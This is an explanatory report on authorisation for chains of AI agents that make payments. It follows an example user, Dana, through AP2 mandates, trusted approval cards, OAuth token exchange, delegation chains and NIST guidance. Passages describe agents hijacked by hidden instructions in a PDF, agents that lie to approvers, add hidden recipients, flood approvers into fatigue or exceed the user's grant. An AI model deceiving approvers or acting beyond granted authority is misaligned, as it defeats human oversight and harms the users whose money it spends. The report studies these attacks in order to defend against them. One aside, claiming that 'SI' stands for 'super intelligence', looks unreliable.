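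A tool can also get the fixed form wrong. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, rated the strongest outside design tested, writes decimal numbers in Python's style instead of following JCS. Three of five sample numbers would have produced a different hash in a checker written in another language. The checker would then refuse a valid payment rather than accept a bad one. Recording amounts in whole cents, such as 25,000 for EUR 250, avoids the problem.

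### What Dana saw when she approved

Binding doesn't prove that Dana understood what she approved. Suppose a hidden instruction in a PDF leads agent A to prepare a payment of EUR 250 to a stranger, and A describes the payment as "Pay invoice 118, EUR 250". If Dana's phone shows only that description, she approves, her phone signs the hash of the payment to the stranger, and every later check succeeds.

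Trusted rendering addresses this by having the gateway write the approval screen, or card, from the payment itself. The card Kodathala and colleagues designed lists every recipient in the title, makes invisible characters visible, and puts the agent's explanation in a box labelled as untrusted. In one test, the user had asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to an attacker's address. All 15 language models acting as approvers approved the request when they saw the agent's description but refused it when they saw the card.

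Across 23 attacks, these models caught 30% when judging from the agent's description and 98% when judging from the card. The card also caused them to refuse 16% of harmless requests, compared with none before. Most of these mistaken refusals occurred because the test materials contained placeholder text instead of real messages. The models cited the placeholder in 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those 88 the rate would have been about 2%.

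The researchers also replayed 609 pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, a public set of tests of attacks that use planted text to hijack an agent. When the agent lied about what it was doing, 54% of attacks got past a simulated approver who saw the agent's description, and 3% got past one who compared the trusted card with the task. However, the rate was still 54% with the card if the simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on screen. Removing the explanation reduced the rate to 5%. A system that shows Dana the card with A's reassuring summary above it may therefore lose most of the card's benefit.

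None of these approvers was a person. The comparing approver checks the whole card more reliably than a person would, and the researchers call it an upper bound. The results show that the card contains the information needed to catch a lie, but they don't show how often Dana would catch one on a busy day.

Banks already use a limited form of binding. European payment rules require the code a payer enters to depend on the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and changing either makes the code invalid. That would stop a payment to a stranger, but not a swap between invoices 118 and 119, which are for the same amount and from the same supplier. In Dana's case, the card and the hash must therefore both include the invoice number.

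Signing on a separate phone added no measurable protection over a trusted card on the agent's own machine. The experiments never let an attacker take over that machine's screen, so they could not show a benefit. The phone provides a signature that Dana's company can later show to C or the bank. But the phone doesn't display what it signs, so the signature is evidence of what she saw only if the page displayed the card accurately.

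### Signed mandates in AP2

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which turns these ideas into a format for purchases. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses signed records called mandates. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy the items, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. The merchant signs the final order, and both mandates contain the hash of that order, so neither works for a different purchase.

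In AP2's direct mode, the user approves the finished order. In autonomous mode, the user signs an open mandate, which contains limits and one agent's public key. That agent later signs a closed mandate for a specific purchase, and the companies that receive it check the purchase against the limits. The consent screen must run on ordinary code, not a language model.

Dana's decisions fit this format only in part:

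| Dana's decision | Nearest equivalent in AP2 |
|---|---|
| This supplier only | Open mandate with a list of allowed payees |
| Up to EUR 400 per invoice | Open mandate with an amount range |
| Until Friday at 17:00 | Expiry time of the open mandate |
| Ask Dana before each payment | No ready-made constraint; direct mode for each invoice |
| Pay invoice 118 once, EUR 250 | Closed mandate that Dana signs |
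| A may pass the work to B and C | Outside the current specification |

The last row shows a serious gap for a chain of agents. AP2 allows in principle for one shopping agent to delegate a mandate to another, but does not define how. The payment method is also a practical obstacle, because C pays by bank transfer, while AP2's documentation lists cards as the initial method and real-time bank transfers as planned.

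Developers can add their own constraints, including one that requires Dana's approval. AP2's *Agent Authorization* says that a company must treat any constraint it does not recognise as failed, and may then ask for a mandate that the user has approved directly. A bank that had never seen Dana's constraint would therefore refuse the payment or ask for her approval, which is what she wants.

A limit can also change meaning if software misreads its unit. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, but its example gives 100.50. Software that followed the definition would either reject that value or read it as about one dollar. Dana's EUR 400 could become EUR 4 in the same way, so her records put "cents" in the field names.

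Kodathala and colleagues attacked AP2's reference code and found that its constraint checks rejected every attempt to change a bound payment, but the parts around those checks had weaknesses. The sample approval card shows the name the merchant chose, while the check uses a separate identifier, so two payees can look the same to the user. A budget limits the total of several payments only if the company using the code stores a running total. Otherwise, two payments that are each below the budget both go through, even if their total exceeds it.

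In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) identify 48 threats to version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026, and rate eight of them as high in at least one set-up. They built their own test system because no complete public deployment existed. Their main conclusion is that a valid signature doesn't show what the user intended if an attacker manipulated the agent before anyone signed.

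The harm this can do to Dana depends on the order of events. If she signs an open mandate before A reads the supplier's PDF, a hidden instruction in the PDF cannot change her list of payees or her EUR 400 ceiling, but it could still cause A to pay EUR 390 for work the supplier never did. In direct mode, Dana sees the final payment but approves it after the PDF has already influenced A, so her protection depends on the card.

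According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), Google has handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance for review and further development, so the standard is not yet settled. Existing card payments may not have a way to carry such a record. Merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do, and the card standards body EMVCo is still working on a framework for doing so, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

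### How much one approval should cover

Approving each payment gives Dana the most control, but only while she reads what she approves. If the supplier sends 20 invoices a week, she gets 20 prompts. If she drops her condition and lets A pay any invoice up to EUR 400, she gets none, but A could spend up to EUR 8,000 a week without her seeing a single invoice. An agent could spend even more by splitting a large sum into more invoices, because her limit applies per invoice.

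Kodathala and colleagues modelled this trade-off with a simulated approver who becomes more careless with each prompt. In their central case, 35% of attacks succeeded when the approver was asked about every action, compared with 62% when asked about none. When the approver was asked only about amounts and new payees, 31% succeeded, mostly through actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking of these policies changes with the assumed rate of fatigue, so the figures don't identify a best one.

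An agent can also cause fatigue deliberately by sending many requests. In tests with an imperfect simulated approver, this flooding always worked when the gateway set no limits. It still succeeded in 45–60% of trials when the researchers limited the number of requests and locked out an agent after three refusals.

Their gateway offers a middle course, an "allow similar" option that covers later payments to the same payee. Only the amount, up to a cap, and some free text can vary, and the option limits the number of uses, the total amount and the time period. In a test where the agent tried to extend an approval to a new recipient, the option cut the agent's success rate from 20% to zero when the approver read the card but sometimes missed details. It raised the rate from 30% to 70% when the approver often approved without reading, because one careless "yes" also covered later actions.

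Dana can calculate the risk before she agrees to such an option. If A may make up to n payments without asking, each of at most m euros, with a total cap of T euros, the most it can spend this way is the smaller of n × m and T. For ten payments of up to EUR 100 and a cap of EUR 600, the maximum is EUR 600. If eight of the week's 20 invoices are under EUR 100 and total EUR 520, Dana answers 12 prompts instead of 20.

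When the invoices arrive together, Dana can instead approve them in one prompt, on a card that lists each number, payee and amount, although she is more likely to skim a list of 20 than a single invoice. The gateway should still create a separate single-use approval for each line, so that C can pay invoice 118 once even if Dana strikes out invoice 119.

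## Making every framework read the record the same way

Dana's signature on a record proves that she signed it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that B and C understand it as she did. If her standing permission stated only "max: 400" and "until: Friday 17:00", B and C would receive the same characters and find the signature valid, yet they could apply different limits.

| Wording | B's reading | C's reading | Result |
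|---|---|---|---|
| max: 400 | Per payment | In total | B expects two invoices of EUR 250 to go through, but C pays only one |
| max: 400 | Before tax | Including tax | B accepts an invoice for EUR 350 plus 19% tax, and C refuses it at EUR 416.50 |
| max: 400 | Euros | Dollars | The ceiling changes with the exchange rate |
| until: Friday 17:00 | Berlin time | New York time | C keeps paying until 23:00 in Berlin |
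| approve: invoice 118 | The invoice is correct | Pay the invoice | C pays before anyone has released the money |

Dana's actual records avoid several of these problems because they give the currency and time zone and name the ceiling "max_cents_per_invoice". They still don't specify whether the ceiling includes tax. A framework without a definition of this field would also have to interpret it from its name alone. A language model might guess the meaning correctly, but Dana's limit would then depend on that guess.

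Two services can both follow OAuth correctly and still apply different business rules to the same token (Madhira, 2026, *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems*).

### Combining the limits

By the time C calls the bank, it has Dana's limits, any that B added and the rules of its own company. The safe principle is that a payment goes ahead only if every set of limits allows it. For each kind of field, that principle gives a fixed rule:

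| Kind of field | Rule | From A | From B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum per payment | Take the lowest | EUR 400 | EUR 250 | EUR 250 |
| Expiry | Take the earliest | Friday 17:00 | Thursday 18:00 | Thursday 18:00 |
| Allowed actions | Keep only those on every list | Pay, read invoices | Pay | Pay |
| Prohibitions | Keep all of them | Changing bank details | Splitting an invoice | Both |
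| Required approvals | Keep all of them | Dana | None | Dana |
| Permission to delegate | Yes only if everyone agrees | Yes | No | No |

If C asks to pay EUR 300, the bank should refuse, because the ceiling is min(400, 250) = 250. A check against A's record alone would have allowed the payment. Adding a company ceiling of EUR 1,000 at C leaves the limit at min(400, 250, 1,000) = 250. The order of merging doesn't matter, so frameworks that combine the same limits at different points in the chain get the same result.

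These rules work only when the fields mean the same thing in every framework. EUR 400 per payment and EUR 250 in total are different kinds of limit, so the record must keep both. If two lists have nothing in common, for example when A allows only one supplier and B allows only another, C is not allowed to pay anyone.

B might also pass on a ceiling of EUR 500, more than A gave it. Taking the lowest value would bring the ceiling back to EUR 400 and do no harm. Madhira proposes rejecting the whole chain instead. This could block a valid payment, but an inflated ceiling suggests that B has malfunctioned or that someone has taken it over, in which case the other fields it passed on are suspect too.

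Madhira also treats a missing limit as an attempt to widen authority. If B's record omits the deadline, one framework might still apply A's deadline while another applies none. Rejecting the record prevents this inconsistency.

Taking the lowest value doesn't enforce a total budget when work branches. Suppose A may spend EUR 600 and hands work to B and another agent, D, each with a budget of EUR 600. Neither budget exceeds A's, yet together B and D could spend EUR 1,200. A has to divide the money between them, say EUR 400 and EUR 200, or all payments have to go through one shared counter. The same problem affects a limit on the number of uses.

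Software must also not build a new permission from parts of old ones. If Dana separately allows A to send a courier up to EUR 20, the software must not apply the supplier's EUR 400 limit to the courier. Madhira's rule is to evaluate each permission on its own and combine permissions only where an agreed rule for that type of work explicitly allows it.

An agent that serves several people also needs to intersect their permissions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, gives the example of a finance chief's agent answering questions in a group chat. The finance chief is allowed to see salaries, but others in the chat are not. The agent should use only information that everyone in the chat is allowed to see, and South reports that no standard method exists for this.

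### Testing whether a new limit is narrower

Before accepting B's record, software has to check that A's record already allowed every payment that B's allows. This subset test is simple when the record has typed fields, each declared as a particular kind of value, such as an amount, a time or a list. The software checks that B's amount of 250 is no more than A's 400, that B's Thursday comes before A's Friday, and that every action on B's list is also on A's. If every field passes, B's record is at least as narrow as A's.

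Many companies write their rules as policy code instead. Rego, the language of a widely used policy engine called Open Policy Agent, lets a rule do arithmetic, look up stored data and call other services. Suppose A's rule allows invoices up to EUR 400, while B's allows any invoice below the average of the last ten. B's rule is narrower if that average is EUR 250 but wider if it is EUR 450, so nobody can tell from the code alone whether B's rule stays within A's.

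Removing outside data doesn't solve the problem in general. A Rego rule could allow a request only if its whole-number fields satisfy some equation built from addition and multiplication. Mathematicians have proved that no single method can determine, for every such equation, whether a solution exists. So no program can always tell whether a rule would ever allow anything, let alone whether it allows less than another rule. Running a rule on one proposed payment is still easy, but comparing two rules means accounting for every possible payment.

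Developers could try both rules on a thousand sample payments, which may reveal a mistake but can't prove that none exists. A sounder method is to require each payment to pass both rules. The combination can't allow more than A's rule did, so no subset test is needed. However, C or the bank must then obtain and run A's code with the right data, which A's company may not want to share.

### Restrictions that the reader does not recognise

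Suppose Dana's company adds a new restriction, "pay_only_after: delivery", to its records. C's software is older and has no code for this field, so how it handles the restriction depends on the format.

Many systems use JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which contain signed name-and-value pairs called claims. RFC 7519, the standard that defines JWTs, requires software to ignore any claim it doesn't understand, unless the application specifies otherwise. This lets old software keep working when someone adds a harmless claim, such as a display name, but it is dangerous when the claim is a restriction. If agent C doesn't understand "pay_only_after", it can verify the signature, ignore the restriction and pay for goods that never arrived, without logging an error.

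C can safely ignore a permission it doesn't recognise, because it only ends up with less authority, but ignoring an unknown restriction gives it more authority than Dana granted. C can't tell from an unfamiliar name whether it refers to a permission or a restriction, so the format needs to keep restrictions in a separate, clearly marked place.

RFC 7515, the standard for signing such tokens, offers a partial remedy. A token's header can include a field called "crit", short for critical, which lists extensions that the recipient must understand. If the recipient doesn't know one of them, it must reject the token. A header might look like this, with "pay_rules" as an invented extension:

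```json
{
  "alg": "ES256",
  "crit": ["pay_rules"],
  "pay_rules": "version-2"
}
```

The list covers only header fields, so Dana's company can't add "pay_only_after", which is a claim in the body. The company has to define a header field such as "pay_rules", to show C that the body contains restrictions from version 2 of its rules, and add that field to the list. Older software will then reject the token instead of skipping the restriction.

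Under RFC 9396, the OAuth extension for structured requests, the server refuses unknown types and fields, but this protects only the step at which C asks for a token. The bank that later receives the token runs different software. If the bank has never implemented RFC 9396 and the details arrive as a JWT claim, the default rule lets it ignore all of them. If the token also contains the scope "payments:write", the bank sees only a broad permission to pay. A token with detailed limits should therefore not include a broad scope that works without them.

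| Where Dana's company puts the new restriction | What software that doesn't know it should do | Effect on the payment |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary JWT claim | Ignore it | The payment can go through |
| An extension listed in "crit" | Reject the token | The payment stops |
| A structured request under RFC 9396 | Refuse the request | C gets no token |
| A constraint in Madhira's format | Deny the action | The payment stops |

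Refusal can block legitimate payments. As soon as Dana's company introduces "pay_only_after", payments stop at every partner whose software doesn't support it, even payments for goods that have arrived. B needs a way to find out which restrictions C can enforce before sending it work.

### A proposed common standard

Madhira, a technology executive, proposes a single standard that would address most of these problems. It separates the signed container, such as a JWT, from the permissions inside it and from the engine that evaluates them. Companies could choose their own containers and engines, but the permissions would have one fixed meaning. Each record would list the agent, the issuer, the permitted actions and the constraints on them.

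The constraints come in four basic types:

| Type | How a later agent may narrow it | Example for invoice 118 |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric limit | Lower a maximum or raise a minimum | No more than EUR 250 |
| Time window | Choose a period inside the earlier one | Until Friday 17:00, Berlin time |
| List of values | Remove allowed values or add forbidden ones | Only this supplier's account |
| Text pattern | Match fewer names | Exactly "invoices/118" |

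Madhira deliberately keeps the list of types short. It leaves out regular expressions, a common language for text patterns, because systems use different dialects and some patterns take a checker extremely long to process. Developers can add other types if they define how to evaluate them, how to narrow them and what happens on failure.

Every constraint must pass, and an unknown type or missing information means denial. The aim is for any two engines with the same record, request, definitions and field mappings to always reach the same decision. C's company may still add stricter rules, so two companies can give different answers to the same request without misreading Dana's terms.

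A shared vocabulary defines what the fields mean. It has 27 basic names, including "core.amount" for the sum in the current action and "core.total_budget" for the overall maximum. Industries can add their own terms in numbered versions. A company can keep the field names in its own software, but it needs a published mapping, for example from "transfer_value" to "core.amount". If the mapping is missing, outdated or contradictory, the engine denies the request.

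Madhira acknowledges that a wrong mapping could make an engine apply the right rule to the wrong field. The proposal includes a check that both fields hold the same type of data, but a mapping that swapped the current amount and the total budget would still pass because both are decimal numbers.

The proposal also lets B check compatibility before the call. C's company would publish a signed file listing the vocabularies and versions it supports, the issuers it trusts and the information it requires. B could discover that C doesn't support "pay_only_after" and choose another payment company before sending any of Dana's details. C would still check compatibility itself when the request arrived, because B might have an old copy of the file.

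### Trying the proposal on an insurance claim

One of Madhira's two main examples is an insurance claim that passes between agents for intake, fraud checks, valuation, negotiation and payment. In the worked trace of one decision, an invented insurer, MegaInsure, lets its negotiating agent settle two kinds of car claim for between USD 500 and USD 5,000, on 18 April 2026 only. At 14:32 that day, the agent offers a repair firm, BodyShopCo, USD 3,200 for a collision claim.

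BodyShopCo's engine first checks the signature, the issuer, the intended recipient and the agent's key, then whether the record has expired or been revoked. Next it compares the action, time, amount and claim type with the permission. It also checks for a workflow number, which BodyShopCo's own rule requires. The settlement passes every check, so the engine allows it. An offer of USD 7,500 fails because it exceeds the ceiling.

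Both results are correct, but the basic standard doesn't track earlier actions. If the agent submits the USD 3,200 settlement a second time that afternoon, every constraint passes again. Ten separate settlements of USD 5,000 would also pass, for a total of USD 50,000. Madhira proposes an optional extension for cumulative limits, in which the record points to a trusted counter and the engine denies the request if it can't reach that counter.

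The ceiling is also labelled "USD", but the written evaluation rule compares only the numbers. An offer of 4,900 in a more valuable currency would pass even if it were worth more than USD 5,000. MegaInsure could prevent this by adding a list constraint that permits only dollars, but that still depends on the person who writes the record.

In the insurance example, the negotiator must also know when to refer a case to a human adjuster or another authority. The engine, however, can only return "allow" or "deny". It can attach a reason to a denial, which other software may use to start a review, but none of the four constraint types can express "ask this person first".

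That omission is serious for Dana. Her company could issue one record for the standing permission and another for each approval, but under the proposal the recipient's own workflow rules determine whether it needs both. A bank whose rules don't require both could accept the standing permission alone and pay invoice 119. As in AP2, a custom constraint requiring her approval would be safer.

If the record were limited to invoice 118 and EUR 250, the basic constraints would stop every wrong order C might send to the bank except the second payment of invoice 118.

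The trace involves only one permission, from an insurer to its agent, so it doesn't test a chain either. Madhira advises against passing delegated authority between companies by default. A signed chain can show where authority came from, but not which company's software and safeguards produced the action. Madhira prefers that each company's agent act under its own authorisation unless the companies explicitly agree otherwise.

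In Dana's chain, that would mean B calls C as a service, and C checks her limits and then uses its own login at the bank. The bank would again be unable to check what Dana decided. Her company would need an agreement under which C passes her record to the bank and the bank evaluates it.

Madhira has published rules and pseudocode but no working engine. The paper lists a reference implementation, speed measurements and a shared set of test cases as future work. The promise of identical decisions remains untested until independent developers run the same cases through different engines.

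### AuthZEN and the question put to a policy engine

Companies often separate the program that blocks or releases an action from the policy engine that decides whether to allow it. AuthZEN, an OpenID Foundation project, standardises the messages between them. C's request for EUR 300 could look like this:

```json
{
  "subject": {"type": "agent", "id": "agent-C"},
  "action": {"name": "pay_invoice"},
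  "resource": {"type": "invoice", "id": "118"},
  "context": {
    "amount_cents": 30000,
    "currency": "EUR"
  }
}
```

The engine would answer:

```json
{"decision": false}
```

AuthZEN lets a company change its policy engine without rewriting every program that consults it, but it does not define the meaning of "amount_cents" or the rule used to answer a request. Two banks could receive the same request and apply different limits. Madhira's proposal covers the permission that travels with the agent. Madhira describes it as complementary to AuthZEN, since an engine could answer an AuthZEN request by evaluating a portable record.

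AuthZEN could reduce the translation problem inside Dana's company even without a universal record. If A's and B's frameworks both query the same engine, only that engine has to interpret her limits. The frameworks still have to supply correct facts, including amounts in the right unit. C could use the engine too, but Dana's company would have to give an outside firm access to it and keep it available whenever C needs to make a payment.

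### What the OpenID Foundation and NIST ask for

South concludes that existing OAuth systems work well when an agent uses several tools within one company and a person is present, but less well across companies, over long periods or through chains of agents. The handoff from B to C is therefore the hardest step in Dana's case.

The paper asks standards bodies to speed up work on delegation and avoid a patchwork of proprietary identity systems. It also calls for agents to act as users' delegates instead of impersonating them, for permissions to narrow at each handoff, and for the final service to be able to verify each step back to the user. Because withdrawing permission from a long chain remains largely unsolved, South suggests limiting how many actions an agent may take. If an agent may make only one payment, a delay in withdrawing its permission can cause at most one wrong payment.

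These requirements for a standard don't define its fields. South suggests letting an AI system translate a plain-language instruction into machine-readable rules while the user approves the original instruction. This could introduce a misunderstanding before anyone signs the record. If Dana writes "up to 400 for this supplier" and the system records EUR 400 per payment when she meant EUR 400 in total, every framework could read the record the same way and still apply the wrong limit. Dana needs to see the resulting rules as well as her own sentence.

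The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its work on the subject in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how delegation should work, and how to link an agent's identity to a human's approval. They also ask how to keep permissions minimal when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need. Their candidate standards include OAuth, MCP, and systems for identifying software and managing accounts.

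The concept paper limits the first project to uses within enterprises, where companies have more control over agents and the systems they reach. It leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. A and B would fit that scope, but C might not, depending on how much trust the two companies had already established.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses. In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* drew on those responses to recommend building on existing identity standards. It named RFC 9396 for making permissions more specific and AuthZEN for connecting programs to external policy engines. It also pointed to transaction tokens, which are meant to carry authorisation details through a chain of calls and help narrow them along the way. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidance on protecting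 tokens from misuse.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which NIST posted on 27 October, sets out ten principles. They cover both enterprise and consumer uses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The principles call for each agent to have its own identity, with minimal and temporary access that a company can revoke. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and require a tamper-evident log that the agent cannot alter.

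To prevent confused-deputy attacks, the principles combine delegation and minimal access with deterministic decisions, where the same inputs always produce the same answer. Madhira's engines are also meant to be deterministic, but two deterministic engines can still disagree. C's engine could always treat EUR 400 as a limit on each payment while the bank's engine always treats it as a limit on the total.

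According to Biometric Update, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles. It plans demonstrations in enterprise and consumer settings, followed by a practice guide. The project page from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes the project as "potential" and lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies now have to use for AI.

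## Passing the decision through an authorisation server

Even if every framework gave Dana's fields the same meaning, her decision would still have to get from A to C unaltered. One method is to have an authorisation server check every handoff and issue a new token for the next agent, so no agent has to vouch for its own authority.

### One exchange, message by message

RFC 8693, which Jones and colleagues published in 2020 through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind the OAuth standards, defines the exchange as one request and one reply. Suppose A asks B on Thursday at 10:00 to pay invoice 118 and sends its own token with the work. B then sends a request to the authorisation server of Dana's company. These are the main parameters, with shortened values:

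| Parameter | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| grant_type | token-exchange | Asks for one token in return for another |
| subject_token | The token B received from A | Identifies the person B wants to act for, Dana |
| actor_token | B's own identity token | Identifies who will act |
| audience | invoice-service | Names the service where B will use the new token |
| scope | pay:invoice-118 | Lists the rights B wants |

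The server validates both tokens and applies its own policy on whether B may act for Dana. In deciding, it can use an optional claim in A's token, "may_act", which names a party that may become the actor. Jones and colleagues leave most other decisions to each company, including whether B must authenticate itself. If a company doesn't require this, anyone who steals A's token can exchange it for further tokens.

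If the server refuses, it returns an error code. If it agrees, the reply contains a new token, its type and its lifetime. The new token might contain these claims:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.danas-company.example",
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "invoice-service",
  "scope": "pay:invoice-118",
  "exp": 1791447000,
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-B",
    "act": {"sub": "agent-A"}
  }
}
```

The "sub" claim (subject) still names Dana, because the authority is hers. The outer "act" claim (actor) names B, which is acting now, and the "act" inside it names A, which acted before. The number after "exp" is the expiry time in seconds since 1970, here 10:10 on Thursday.

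The server may give B a narrower token than A's, but RFC 8693 doesn't require it to. The exchange also doesn't invalidate A's token or link the two tokens. If Dana cancels her permission at 10:02, B's token still works until 10:10, unless her company has built its own way to pass on the cancellation.

### What a service cannot learn from earlier actors

Under RFC 8693, the earlier actors in a nested "act" claim are informational only. A service can log A's name, but it may base its decision only on the token's main claims and the current actor, B.

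If the bank wants to accept only payments that started with A, it can't rely on a plain nested "act", because the authorisation server alone wrote the list of actors and A signed nothing. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) treats nested actors as context from earlier tokens, and the current issuer may not have authenticated them. The IETF's *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026) proposes separately signed evidence for deployments that need more than a visible list of names.

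The list also contains only identities. If B raises the limit from EUR 250 to EUR 390, the bank still sees the same three names, C, B and A. The list does not show whether A allowed B to hand the work on.

### A signed record for each handoff

To fill these gaps, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, propose a further claim, "delegation_chain", which sits beside "act" and holds one record per handoff. The record of A's handoff to B could look like this:

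| Field | Required? | Content for Dana's payment |
|---|---|---|
| delegator_id | Yes | A's identifier, which leads to A's public key |
| delegatee_id | Yes | B's identifier |
| delegation_timestamp | Yes | Thursday 10:00 |
| scope | No | pay:invoice-118 |
| delegated_policy | No | EUR 250, this supplier's account, until Friday 17:00 |
| operation_summary | No | "Pay invoice 118" |
| root_evidence_ref | In some set-ups | A-118, the record of Dana's approval |
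| delegator_signature | Recommended | A's signature |
| as_signature | Yes | The authorisation server's signature |

In this design, A contacts the server and names B as the recipient, so A never has to give B its own token. The server must check that A's token is valid and permits delegation, that the requested scope is no wider than A's, and that B is genuine and active. It also rejects old requests (the recommended limit is five minutes) and may cap the length of the chain (the suggested cap is five handoffs).

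The service that finally receives the token checks the server's signature on every record. It also checks that the agent receiving work in one record is the agent handing it over in the next, that the times are in order and that nobody widened the scope. If any agent in the chain has lost its credentials, the service must reject the whole chain.

Both signatures cover the same fields, in the fixed JSON form that Kodathala's gateway also used. The server's signature stops agents from forging or editing records, so C can't change EUR 250 to EUR 390. C can't delete B's record either, because the server also signs the token as a whole. Because A signs too, someone who breaks into the server can't invent a handoff from A without A's key, and A can't later deny a handoff it signed.

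Dana signs nothing, and her consent appears only as a reference to a record of what the screen displayed and what she clicked. The authorisation server signs this record, so a dishonest server could invent her approval, and an honest A could then sign a handoff that refers to it. Her company could close this gap by storing her phone-signed approval under that reference and letting the bank retrieve it.

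### When Dana has to answer again

The authorisation server can pause an exchange and ask the user. It replies to A with "interaction_required" and a link, which A opens in Dana's browser. Dana sees which agent would receive the work, what that agent could do and whether the work would leave her company. A repeats its request until she answers. By default, it waits at least five seconds between attempts.

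Liu and colleagues say that the server should prompt the user to approve a handoff when the agent is new to the user, when the action is high-risk, or when the work crosses to another organisation without an agreement that covers it. They list financial transactions as high-risk, even with a familiar agent, so Dana would get a prompt at each of her payment's two handoffs. With 20 invoices a week, each handed over separately, she would get 20 prompts to approve the payments and another 40 to approve the handoffs.

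The server may skip the prompt if Dana has given a standing authorisation, for example that A may pass this supplier's invoices to B and B may pass them to C. Liu and colleagues don't specify which rule takes precedence when a standing authorisation covers a high-risk action, so one company's server might prompt her 40 times and another's not at all. It makes sense for Dana to approve the route once and each payment separately, because answering a prompt about C's identity doesn't replace her decision on invoice 118.

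The written flow shows only A opening the link. B has no contact with Dana, so to hand off to C, it would need some way to get the link to her, perhaps back through A.

### Adding C, and where the design is weak

When B hands over to C at 10:05, the server puts a new record in front of the old one. Without the signatures and optional fields other than scope, the chain is:

```json
{
  "delegation_chain": [
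    {
      "delegator_id": "agent-B",
      "delegatee_id": "agent-C",
      "delegation_timestamp": 1791446700,
      "scope": "pay:invoice-118"
    },
    {
      "delegator_id": "agent-A",
      "delegatee_id": "agent-B",
      "delegation_timestamp": 1791446400,
      "scope": "pay:invoice-118"
    }
  ]
}
```

No record covers Dana's own grant to A. The draft is inconsistent about whether to include one. Its main examples start with A's handoff to B, but a passage on attacks includes an extra record from the user to A. Two developers could therefore build chains of different lengths for the same job.

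The optional fields cause a more serious problem. If A signs a record that omits both the scope and the policy, A has confirmed only that it handed something to B at 10:00. A compromised server could attach this genuine signature to a token that lets B pay every invoice. The request format also has no parameter for sending A's signature to the server, so developers would have to invent one.

Liu and colleagues require the bank to check that the scope never grew from one token to the next. But the bank receives only the last token. If the records omit the scope, the bank has no earlier scope to compare with the last token's, and can only trust that the server did the check.

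The draft leaves implementers to compare policies. It allows a service to rely on the server's signature when the policy language, such as Rego, is too expressive for an automatic subset test. One of the draft's examples shows the risk. A gives B a policy that allows only "cart_op" (shopping cart operations), and B gives C a policy that allows "inventory_check" for item 123. The code compares exact action names, so C's policy allows an action that B's does not. A service that ran both policies on C's request would refuse it, but one that relied on the signature would accept it.

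In the draft's longest example, the user clicks "Allow shopping assistant to manage cart". The log attached to the token then contains the entry "User said 'manage cart', delegated to inventory operations". All the signatures in such a chain can be valid even though the agents have gone beyond what the user agreed to. In Dana's case, the equivalent would be treating "pay invoice 118" as permission to correct the supplier's bank details.

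The design also covers only linear chains. If B gives invoice 118 to both C and another payment company, the server can issue two tokens, each with a correct chain. Neither RFC 8693 nor delegation_chain requires the server to count the tokens, so both could pay the invoice unless Dana's company adds a shared counter.

Each handoff adds a record of about 500 to 1,000 bytes to the token, so five handoffs can take up 5 KB. Many web servers accept only 8 KB of headers. The authorisation server can store the chain and put a link to it in the token, but the bank must then make another call to read it.

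### Showing the chain and proving it

Even a well-built chain may reveal more than the companies want. The bank would learn which agents Dana's company uses and who supplies them. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, treat disclosure and proof as two separate choices, which gives six profiles. This is what the bank would get from each when C presents its token:

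| Agents shown in the token | Declared: the server vouches for the chain | Verified: each agent also signs its step |
|---|---|---|
| All | A, B and C, on the server's word | A, B and C, with signed evidence of each step |
| A selection | For example A and C, or no names at all | The same selection, with signed evidence of the steps |
| Current agent only | C | C, with signed evidence of the earlier steps for later review |

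In the verified profiles, each agent signs a proof that covers the job, the part of the chain it may see and the intended next recipient. The token carries a value computed from all the steps so far, so nobody can remove B from the history undetected. An auditor can check this later only if someone has kept the signed proofs. The declared profiles are simpler, but they assume that no agent colludes with its own authorisation server.

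A token that uses one of these profiles is explicitly marked as doing so, and its visible "act" claim then becomes authoritative. The bank could then enforce a rule that payments must start with A, provided that the token discloses A. If the token disclosed only the current agent, the bank would learn only that C is calling, which it already knows from C's login. The bank may not guess at hidden agents, and no agent can switch to a different profile partway through the job.

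For Dana's payment, a verified selection of A and C would satisfy the bank's rule and keep B's identity private. It would not include the EUR 250 amount or the ban on paying invoice 119, because Prasad and colleagues leave business rules out of their design. Her company would still need delegation_chain or structured authorisation details to pass those on.

McGuinness's actor profile deals with a more basic problem, which is how to name an agent. Two companies may each have an "agent-C", so the profile requires the name to come with the issuer or naming system it belongs to:

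```json
{
  "act": {
    "iss": "https://auth.c-company.example",
    "sub": "agent-C",
    "sub_profile": "ai_agent"
  }
}
```

The last field classifies the actor, so a bank could apply stricter rules to AI agents than to ordinary services. The profile also distinguishes the agent from the OAuth client, the registered application through which it connects. If C's company ran ten agents under one registration, the registration alone wouldn't show which one ordered the payment.

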